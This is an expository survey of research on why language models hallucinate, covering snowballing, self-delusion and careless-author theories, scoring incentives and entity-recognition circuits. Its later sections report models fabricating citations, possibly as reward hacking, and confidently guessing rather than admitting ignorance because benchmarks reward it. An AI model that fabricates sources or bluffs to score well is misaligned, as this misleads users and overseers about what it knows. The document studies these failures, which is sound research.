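When Zhang and colleagues repeated the original test in March 2024, the updated GPT-4 got 76% of the questions wrong and rejected 93% of its false supporting claims. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 89% and 91%. OpenAI had changed both models in the meantime, so the effect was not limited to one version.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked fourteen models from 2023 and 2024 the same three kinds of question. The hallucination score, which is the average share of unsupported claims in a model's answers, was 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Llama-3-70B. These results confirm the high rate of wrong first answers. They don't show how many of the later claims the models would have rejected, because the models weren't asked about those claims in a separate session.

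Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the complete test on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer papers with similar names measure other things. *The Hallucination Snowball* studies pipelines in which one model passes its text to the next. The strongest model tested there, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, detected 87% of hallucinations at the first stage, and the projection for the fourth stage is 60–65%. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) finds that one false claim makes the next more likely in long answers. This is closer to snowballing, but neither paper tests whether the model rejects the later false claim when asked about it separately. The evidence for snowballing in the strict sense therefore comes from models two to three years old, and today's reasoning models no longer have to begin with the answer.

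### Why a model would stand by its own mistake

Zhang and colleagues predicted that their questions would cause snowballing for two reasons. First, people usually answer "yes" or "no" before they explain, so models trained on human text do the same. Second, the questions need several steps of reasoning, such as following one flight after another to find out whether two cities are connected, but a transformer does a limited amount of computation before each token.

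Theoretical results support the second point for the prime and flight questions, assuming certain widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true. The results apply only to problems above a certain size, so they don't prove that a model cannot judge in one step whether a four-digit number like 9677 is prime. They also don't cover the senator questions, which require a search through remembered facts.

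These properties explain the wrong first answer, but not why the model fails to retract it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in the training text. Writers usually delete mistakes before publishing, so the training text contains few passages in which a writer retracts a claim and many in which each sentence builds on the one before. Models therefore learn to treat the preceding text as correct.

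This is a form of exposure bias. In pretraining data, "No, this number is not prime" mostly comes before a real factorisation, because the writer has worked it out. When the model writes the same words as a guess about a prime, no real factorisation exists, but the model still continues in the usual form with plausible numbers. Zhang and colleagues propose training on examples that give a wrong solution, then an apology, then the right answer.

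### The self-delusion theory

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues gave a more general explanation before the experiments, in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). They argue that a model trained to predict an expert's actions will treat its own choices as evidence about the world when it has to choose the actions itself. They call this self-delusion. In their opening example, a fast-food chatbot says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. If the model produced that sentence at random, it may then treat it as evidence that the restaurant sells cheeseburgers.

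They work the problem through with two boxes, one of which contains a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the number of the box someone opens, and o what is inside. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize:

P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = ½

The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so P(a = 1 | θ = 1) = 1 and P(a = 1 | θ = 2) = 0. The data include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

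As a predictor, the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model correctly predicts a prize every time here, because the expert would not have opened box 1 unless the prize was in it.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it draws box 1 or box 2 with equal probability. Suppose it draws box 1. If it applies the same formula to its own choice, it again assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the actual probability is still 1/2. If it had drawn box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2 instead.

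The mistake is to read the choice as if someone with knowledge had made it. Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a). An intervention comes from outside the process that produced the data, so it tells the model nothing about what was true beforehand. If q is the probability that the model picks box 1, q is the same wherever the prize is, and it cancels out:

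P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The predicted chance of a prize is then also ½, as it should be. An agent can still learn from the effects of its action, for instance by looking in the box, but not from the fact that it chose that box.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to an invented fact. A user asks about a research paper whose author the model doesn't know, and the model happens to guess "Maxwell". The prefix for the next step then includes the statement that Maxwell wrote the paper. In the training text, people who made such statements usually had the paper in front of them.

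Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose ten people are equally likely to be the author, and human writers name the right one 90% of the time. Their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong names, so the chance that a text names Maxwell when someone else wrote the paper is 0.1 / 9, or about 0.011. A model that conditions on the name as if a person had written it gets

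P(Maxwell is the author | the text names Maxwell) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.011 × 0.9) ≈ 0.9

Treating the name as an intervention leaves the probability that it is correct at 0.1. The deluded model instead treats the name as evidence, so if the next sentence gives the author's university, it will name Maxwell's university with great confidence. The details will be consistent with each other, but they all depend on a guess that had a one in ten chance of being right.

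The theory also fits what happened in the new sessions. Without its own "Yes" or "No" in the prefix, the model no longer has the false evidence and relies on the information it had before answering. But the fit is not exact. Ortega and colleagues show that the delusion disappears when the model has access to everything the expert saw. The flight questions list every flight, so an ideal predictor would not treat its own "Yes" as evidence. The theory applies to these questions only if the connection is effectively hidden because the model can't work it out before it answers.

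Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a predictor on its own actions removes the delusion in the limit, and they observe the improvement in small models playing simple games. They suggest that post-training does something similar for chatbots, because the model learns from its own answers. Zhang and colleagues found the effect in models that had already gone through post-training, so even if post-training weakens the effect, it had not eliminated it in those models.

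### The unreliable-author explanation

A competing explanation is that the falsehood in the prefix changes the model's estimate of what kind of author wrote it. Language models are trained on text by both careful and careless authors, and predicting the next sentence well requires estimating which kind wrote the text so far. A mistake in that text makes a careless author more likely, which in turn makes further mistakes more likely.

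Douglas and colleagues, again the nearest theoretical source, point out that a model can be misled about which agent is acting as well as about the state of the world. Their example is a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random therefore win a quarter of the games they begin with a diamond and half of those they begin with a heart.

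Only one in three winning games therefore begins with a diamond. A model trained on these players and told to continue a winning game will begin with a heart two times out of three, although it could have won for certain with diamonds. It picks its first move as if a poor player were going to finish the game.

The same reasoning can be applied to factual claims, again with invented numbers. Suppose 90% of authors are careful and get 2% of their claims wrong, while the other 10% are careless and get 40% wrong. Before reading anything, the model should expect 5.8% of claims to be false. After one false claim, the probability that the author is careless is

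P(careless | false claim) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.69

The expected error rate for the next claim is then 0.69 × 0.4 + 0.31 × 0.02, or about 28%. One mistake has made the next one almost five times as likely, even if the two are unrelated.

The two explanations therefore make different predictions. If the explanation is self-delusion, the model treats the false claim as true, so later errors should support it or follow from it. A model that has wrongly named Maxwell as the author should also give the wrong university, but it should do no worse on the boiling point of water. If the unreliable-author explanation is right, the model should do worse on both questions.

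The two explanations also differ on whether the model has to detect the mistake. Self-delusion should be strongest when the model's knowledge can't rule out the false claim. An obvious falsehood, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, should have little effect because that knowledge outweighs it. If the model is instead inferring a careless author, an obvious falsehood should have a large effect because it is strong evidence of carelessness. An experimenter could place such a sentence at the start of an answer and compare the errors on related and unrelated questions.

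The snowballing experiments don't settle the matter, because Zhang and colleagues checked only the claims offered in support of the wrong answer. The Hale example slightly favours self-delusion. A careless author might well have got the dates and the first college wrong too, but GPT-4 got those right and made an error only where its answer of "Yes" required one.

Evidence from a different task favours the careless-author explanation over self-delusion. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes experiments in which a model looks up numbers and keeps a running sum over many turns. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), mistakes in the history cause further mistakes in both small and large models, but the effect disappears when the models think before answering. Self-delusion doesn't obviously explain this, because an earlier addition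 error gives no support to a later one, whereas a careless author would be expected to keep making errors.

In the same experiments, Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its prefix held only the most recent turns. This would be expected if old mistakes cause new ones, but a shorter prefix may also be easier to process for other reasons. Running sums are also very different from biographies and court rulings, so the result shows at most that something like the unreliable-author effect exists.

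*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations between pieces of text, so it may not involve any inference about the world or the author. In this account, merely mentioning "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John", and a false premise or a repeated wrong answer works the same way. If this is right, a false claim should have some effect even when the prompt labels it as false, because the words are still there. Neither of the other explanations predicts this effect so directly.

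### Objections to the snowballing argument

Snowballing explains GPT-4's second error, the false factorization 13 × 745. GPT-4 had already given the wrong answer about 9677, because it answered in one step a question that needs several. On this reading, the experiments support the amplification claim, that the loop makes an existing error worse, but they don't show where hallucinations begin.

Defenders can reply that the first error also depended on the models writing their answers before their reasoning. The same models answered nearly all the questions correctly when they reasoned first. The facts needed for the senator questions were probably available too, since Ravichander and colleagues found that the correct colleges of senators were commonly present in C4, a large public collection of web text that they used as a stand-in for the training data of the Llama models. If a different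 opening would have led to the right answer, then the loop helped cause the error as well as amplify it.

That reply supports a version of the creation claim, but not one that attributes the errors to the decoding rule. Higher temperatures and beam search made little difference overall, while a prompt that changed the distribution of openings helped. The preference for answering first came from training, but its later effects do depend on the loop.

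The prime questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because every number was prime. *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4 became much worse at identifying primes between March and June 2023. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* examines a version of their test in which all 500 numbers were prime, and adds 500 composite numbers as a control. In both sets, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither could tell primes from composites.

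The essay also describes how GPT-4 listed the possible factors of a number and declared, without doing the divisions, that none of them divided it. This casts doubt on the improvement that Zhang and colleagues found with step-by-step prompting, which cut GPT-4's error rate on primes from 74.8% to 7.4%. The prompt may only have switched GPT-4's default guess from "composite" to "prime". Zhang and colleagues also noticed that some of the correct answers rested on invalid reasoning.

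A similar problem affects the separate sessions. The question there was whether a false factor divides the number, so the correct answer was always "No". A model that tends to answer "No" to questions about numbers would call primes composite and then appear to recognise its own mistakes. The March 2024 rerun looks suspiciously like this, since GPT-4 called 98.8% of the primes composite and rejected 96.8% of its false factorisations.

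The flight and senator questions are better evidence, because the wrong answer was "Yes" and the later rejection was "No". A general preference for one word can't produce both. In the Hale example, the model also supplied the right college without being prompted towards it. Still, the models could have had different habits for different kinds of question. Testing true claims in the separate sessions would have shown whether the models accepted them.

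Another objection is that rejecting a claim is easier than avoiding it. A prime has no true factorisation, so once GPT-4 has written that one is composite, it can only invent factors, leave the answer unexplained or take it back. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 take an answer back in a limited number of cases. The experiment therefore measures how rarely the models retract a mistake. It doesn't compare the same explanation with and without the wrong first word, which would require setting that word by hand and keeping the question the same.

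Finally, Zhang and colleagues chose their questions to provoke snowballing. People rarely ask a chatbot whether 9677 is prime, and a model is less likely to start with a wrong guess when a question requires recalling only one fact. The 83% error rate on these question sets therefore doesn't measure how often snowballing occurs in ordinary use.

Defenders answer that the experiment was meant to show that the effect exists, and that hard questions are legitimate for that purpose. None of the prompts contained a false premise or was meant to mislead the model, and people do ask yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether two medicines are safe together or whether a contract allows a tenant to leave early. The questions with three problems in one also show that a model can commit to an answer too early even when the user has asked it to reason first. Zhang and colleagues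 raised the separate hypothesis that one false claim leads to others in biographies and similar long answers, but they did not test it.

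## The case that training and scoring produce hallucinations

Snowballing begins with a wrong answer, and the experiments on it don't establish where that answer comes from. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, all then at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech trace it to training in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that pretraining leaves a model with a tendency to state falsehoods, and that the tendency survives because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

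The preprint opens with an example about Kalai's own birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. The spread of dates suggests that the model had not learned the birthday, in which case decoding only determined which wrong date it gave.

### From generating to classifying

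The first half of the argument rests on comparing two tasks, writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. A model that writes only true statements must in some sense be able to do the second task, so a model that can't will write some false statements. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem.

Take all the plausible texts of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors at all, which makes the model's task easier than it really is. They then imagine a sorting test. Half of the items come from the training distribution, and the other half are random errors from E. The model counts a text as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise counts it as an error. For any model,

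err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text drawn from the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model sorts wrongly. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because most questions have many more wrong answers than right ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts that the model counts as valid. Then δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to T and the total probability of T in the training distribution.

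The proof covers the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model classifies one as valid only if it assigns that text a probability above 1/|E|, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other kind of mistake is to count a valid text as an error. The model gives each such text a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they receive at most |V|/|E|. But if δ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. Only a little of that total can go to valid texts, and the rest goes to errors.

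For example, suppose a model's training data doesn't include a certain bus driver's birthday. Leaving aside leap years and "I don't know", there is one valid answer and 364 errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. T is empty, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

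If the model instead gave all its probability to one wrong date, it would be wrong every time, but δ would be 1 and the bound would fall to zero. The theorem therefore constrains only models that are reasonably calibrated in this sense. Pretraining should produce such models, because if a model gave too much or too little total probability to T, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce its training loss. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

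A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it fits the training text badly, and its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. They point out that a system combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator could answer the questions it covers, decline the rest and never hallucinate.

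The theorem holds whatever causes the model to sort badly. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so base models rarely misspell words. Counting letters is hard because models read tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Birthdays are the extreme case, because no pattern connects a person to a date.

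In a talk with the same title as the preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) calls the work "entirely theoretical". The theorem holds for any model, but whether it explains a particular model's hallucinations depends on how large err_iiv and δ are for that model and kind of question.

### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate that could in principle be checked against the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

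This claim concerns errors about people whose birthdays are absent from the training data, not a failure to retain birthdays that appear only once. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how common the absent people are, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, 200 of which are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The method estimates that the next statement would have roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new. A model that has to give a date for that person would be right one time in 365.

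In full, the bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples N, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the bound is about 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million, so the round figure of 20% applies only to a very large training set.

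The proof also shows that a model can come close to this minimum. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that memorises every fact it has seen, even those it saw only once, and chooses at random among the possible answers for facts it has not seen. This model is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate.

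Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a quarter of the answers about birthdays say "I don't know." Those answers reflect what the writers didn't know, not what the model hasn't seen. A calibrated model learns to abstain a quarter of the time, so it still invents a date for three quarters of the questions about people it has never read about.

The evidence for the once-seen result is partly indirect. Kalai and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, which they say "largely corroborates" the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. They also point out that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which appear many times in training data.

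References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Authors and publishers mention a publication in many places, so its singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. They are right, but this means a high error rate cannot count against the theory. Only a calibrated base model with an error rate clearly below the minimum could count against it.

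### Scoring that rewards guessing

The theorem covers base models, but people mostly use post-trained models. Post-training can reduce hallucination considerably, so the second half of the argument has to explain why some remains. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A model with a 25% chance of being right, for example, earns an average of 0.25 points by guessing and none by abstaining.

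A penalty for errors changes that. If a wrong answer costs three points, the same guess earns 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points on average. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. (The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* article.)

| Penalty for an error | Guess if confidence is above | Average score of a guess at 25% confidence | Average score of a guess at 80% confidence |
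|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.5 | −1 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, an admission of ignorance may get only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

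*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same gap in four older benchmarks, and adds that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for open ones. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, while a blind guess at a birthday earns less than 0.003. Guessing a birthday still scores better than abstaining, but the advantage is so small that it may hardly affect training. The incentive to guess is therefore weakest for the arbitrary facts that the first half of the argument is about, unless the model has some idea of the answer.

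Benchmarks affect models mainly through developers, who choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. OpenAI concedes in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its summary of the preprint, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The effect is more direct when developers use a benchmark's right-or-wrong marking as the reward in reinforcement learning.

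The summary compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. But the example also shows that the incentive isn't decisive, because OpenAI released a model that abstains on about half the questions while most leading benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining.

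### What the account implies about decoding

The two versions of the paper seem inconsistent about next-word prediction. According to the preprint, the analysis "does not rely on properties of next-word prediction", but according to the abstract in *Nature*, next-word prediction is a source of the pressure to hallucinate.

The two passages don't conflict, because they refer to different things. In the *Nature* article, next-word prediction means training a model to fit the distribution of text step by step, which by the chain rule amounts to fitting complete texts. The preprint argues that a model that fitted the same distribution without going word by word would face the same bound. The theorem is identical in both versions. Next-word pretraining is the usual way to produce a model with a small δ, but the proof doesn't depend on the order in which the model writes.

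Kalai and colleagues argue in the preprint that, from a purely statistical point of view and "ignoring computation", producing one word at a time matters no more for a model than for a human speaker. They reject the tempting explanation that the error comes from an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which the model cannot complete correctly. In their account, the opening is common because statements of birthdays are common in the text the model learned to imitate.

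The words "ignoring computation" matter for the flight and prime questions, where the models answered before they had done the necessary steps. Elsewhere, the preprint allows for such errors by listing computational difficulty as a separate cause. But the bound derives errors from a failure to tell valid texts from invalid ones, so it does not predict snowballed claims, which a model rejects when asked about them separately. The framework also counts a biography with one falsehood the same as one with ten, so it can't show whether the first falsehood led to the others.

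The bound also does not rule out that decoding creates hallucinations. The supplement describes a model that memorises everything it has seen. Suppose again that a quarter of the answers in its training text are "I don't know". When asked about a person it has never read about, the model assigns a probability of 25% to "I don't know" and about 0.2% to each of the 365 dates. Sampling therefore produces a false date about 75% of the time.

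A procedure that picked the most probable complete answer would choose "I don't know" every time. For people the model has read about, it would pick the right date, which has a probability of 75%. It would therefore remove all the hallucinations and lose hardly any correct answers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the resulting output no longer abstains as often as the training text does and so isn't calibrated. (If a fifth of the questions are about unseen people, δ rises from 0 to 0.35, and the bound falls below zero.)

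Greedy decoding might not achieve this. If every answer with a date begins "The birthday is", that opening has a total probability of 75% and is more likely than "I don't know", just as "The" was more likely than "MIT" in the university example. If those answers contain only the date, no month has a probability above about 6%, so greedy decoding would begin with "I don't know".

In this toy case, pretraining explains why the model lacks the fact, and the decoding rule determines whether the reader gets a false date. The case is artificial because it allows only one wording for each answer and for "I don't know", and a chatbot's post-training changes all these probabilities. But it shows that a minimum error rate for a calibrated model does not hold for every procedure applied to that model.

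### What happens when errors carry a penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring would help by running four leading models of early 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In another, it also stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, which the researchers call an open rubric.

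Each cell in the table gives the figure without the safeguard, then the figure with it. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The last column uses a prompt with scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score, scoring not stated | Net score, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
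| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, but it also lowered its accuracy by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe. Stating the scoring rule helped even without the safeguard, raising Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22. The models could therefore hold back many wrong answers when the prompt included a reason to do so.

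With open rubrics, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because it comes from a different procedure. There is no reason to abstain when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers changed the safeguard in that case to pick the better of the two answers.

Smaller models also responded to the instructions. In a new run without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt made clear that errors carried no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5% and got 76.7% wrong, while its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, higher than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions. The number of false answers from the same model thus depended heavily on how the prompt described the scoring.

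These experiments change only the prompt, so they test how an already trained model reacts to a penalty. They don't show that penalties in training would produce a model that hallucinates less, or that right-or-wrong marking made current models hallucinate. *I-CALM* (2026) lists several existing training methods that teach abstention through explicit "don't know" outputs or through rewards that account for abstention, though its own method leaves the model unchanged.

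*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares open models at successive stages of training on 900 questions about court cases, computing research and medicine. Across the original twelve versions, citation fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. A control prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without asking for citations had a smaller effect, so the request for citations itself had an effect beyond that of length.

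This appears to support the view that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. The model scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

But a more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi had preregistered that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting. The questions included some about obscure but real works and others that had no genuine citation. A model that fabricates only because it can't recall the source should fabricate about equally often on both, while a model trained to fabricate should do so at different rates. The predicted pattern did not appear in twelve models, or after Naboulsi added three more. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking,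 in which a model scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for, is possible but unproven.

Instruction-following could explain the same results, because a model trained to do what users ask will supply citations when they ask for them. Naboulsi notes that proving the reward is responsible would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The low rate before post-training doesn't refute the theorem about base models, because a base model that offers few citations has few opportunities to invent one, and these questions weren't a sample of its training text.

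### The objection from users

In the best-known public criticism, Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing accepts most of the analysis and agrees that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucination. But Xing objects that users want confident answers to any question and would dislike a chatbot that often declined. Estimating the certainty of an answer also takes more computation than guessing. Xing argues that changing the benchmarks won't be enough as long as those commercial incentives remain.

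Xing's objection is to the remedy more than to the explanation, and it identifies a second incentive to guess besides benchmarks. The *Nature* article doesn't reply to Xing by name, but open rubrics address part of the concern, since a model that has learned to adjust to stated stakes could still guess when a user wants it to. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. Someone who asks when a relative should take a medicine, for example, doesn't specify the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model has to judge the stakes itself.

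Some prominent tests now penalise errors. AA-Omniscience does so in its net score, and hallucination rates on it have fallen since its launch. This fits the scoring argument, but the models also changed in many other ways over the same period.

Penalizing wrong answers is also less effective when a model misjudges its chances of being right. In the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues also told models that they would be scored by rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points. Models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four still had negative scores, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The prompt had told them exactly when to abstain, so the scoring rule alone can't explain the remaining errors.

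## The case that models fail to recognise what they do not know

Prompting a model to abstain when it is unsure only works if its internal processing separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Some researchers think models hallucinate because they fail to register, while processing a question, that they lack a fact. In their account, an answer is already the likely continuation before the model writes anything, so the decoding procedure only has to pick a probable token to start a false answer.

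### The default-refusal circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, handles questions about people. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", each active only on certain kinds of text. Many features match something a person can name, such as Texas or an apology. For a given prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened each other, then tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

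One of their examples is Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know. When the model had to continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it apologised and said it had no definite record of him. The map for the conversation suggests the following steps:

1. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features. These favour an opening such as "I apologize", so declining is the default.
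2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. This also seems to happen by default for any name.
3. If the model has learned a good deal about the person, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and weaken both of the other groups.
4. Meanwhile, features related to sport favour naming a sport. The first token depends on which side is stronger.

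Michael Jordan's name triggers the third step, so the model answers "Basketball". Batkin's name doesn't, and the apology wins.

A model can hallucinate when the third step happens even though it lacks the answer. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of the "known answer" features was active for Batson.

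Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly. Strengthening the "known" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin and invent a paper for Batson. Weakening them in the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model decline to answer. The Karpathy result matters most for the question of cause because the researchers removed a naturally occurring hallucination, but the result comes from a single prompt.

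Other results fit less well. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most changes had an interesting effect only when they were very large compared with normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The experiments therefore show that the mechanism exists in one model, but they do not measure how many of that model's hallucinations it causes.

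Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes these errors as misfires that can happen when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Karpathy's case doesn't quite fit, because the model had enough information about his field to choose a plausible paper and lacked one particular fact. Recognising a person is a poor guide to whether the model can answer a given question about them.

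### Steering recognition in open models

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a related mechanism in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small open models from Google. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and prompted the models for details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled a name as known to a model if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

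They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of components, only a few of which are active at once. For each component they computed a separation score:

s = f(unknown) − f(known)

Here f is the share of names of each kind on which the component is active. A hypothetical component active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The components that worked best across all four types of name were in the model's middle layers. One of them was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

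A high score is only a correlation. To test whether the components affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's activations at the name and just after the question, a technique called steering:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the original activation, d is the direction of the component, and α is the strength of the push. They applied this to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model decline to answer almost all of them. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often, which suggests the model normally uses it. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

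When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component, later parts of the network also attended less to the name, even if it was well known. These parts normally use the name to retrieve facts, so the recognition signal may influence both whether the model answers and which facts it can retrieve.

As in the Anthropic experiments, the pushes were large, about twice the size of the model's own activations. A push that strong can replace one false statement with another instead of producing a refusal. For Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma, the unsteered model gave a birthplace of Berlin. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer. At 500, within the range used for the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player.

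### Why an invented name gets an answer

The loop explains why a biography follows the opening "Orla Pensett was", but not why the model starts a biography for one name and an apology for another. The prompts about Karpathy and Batson differ only in the name, and the same decoding rule applies to both, so the difference in response must come from how the model processes the name.

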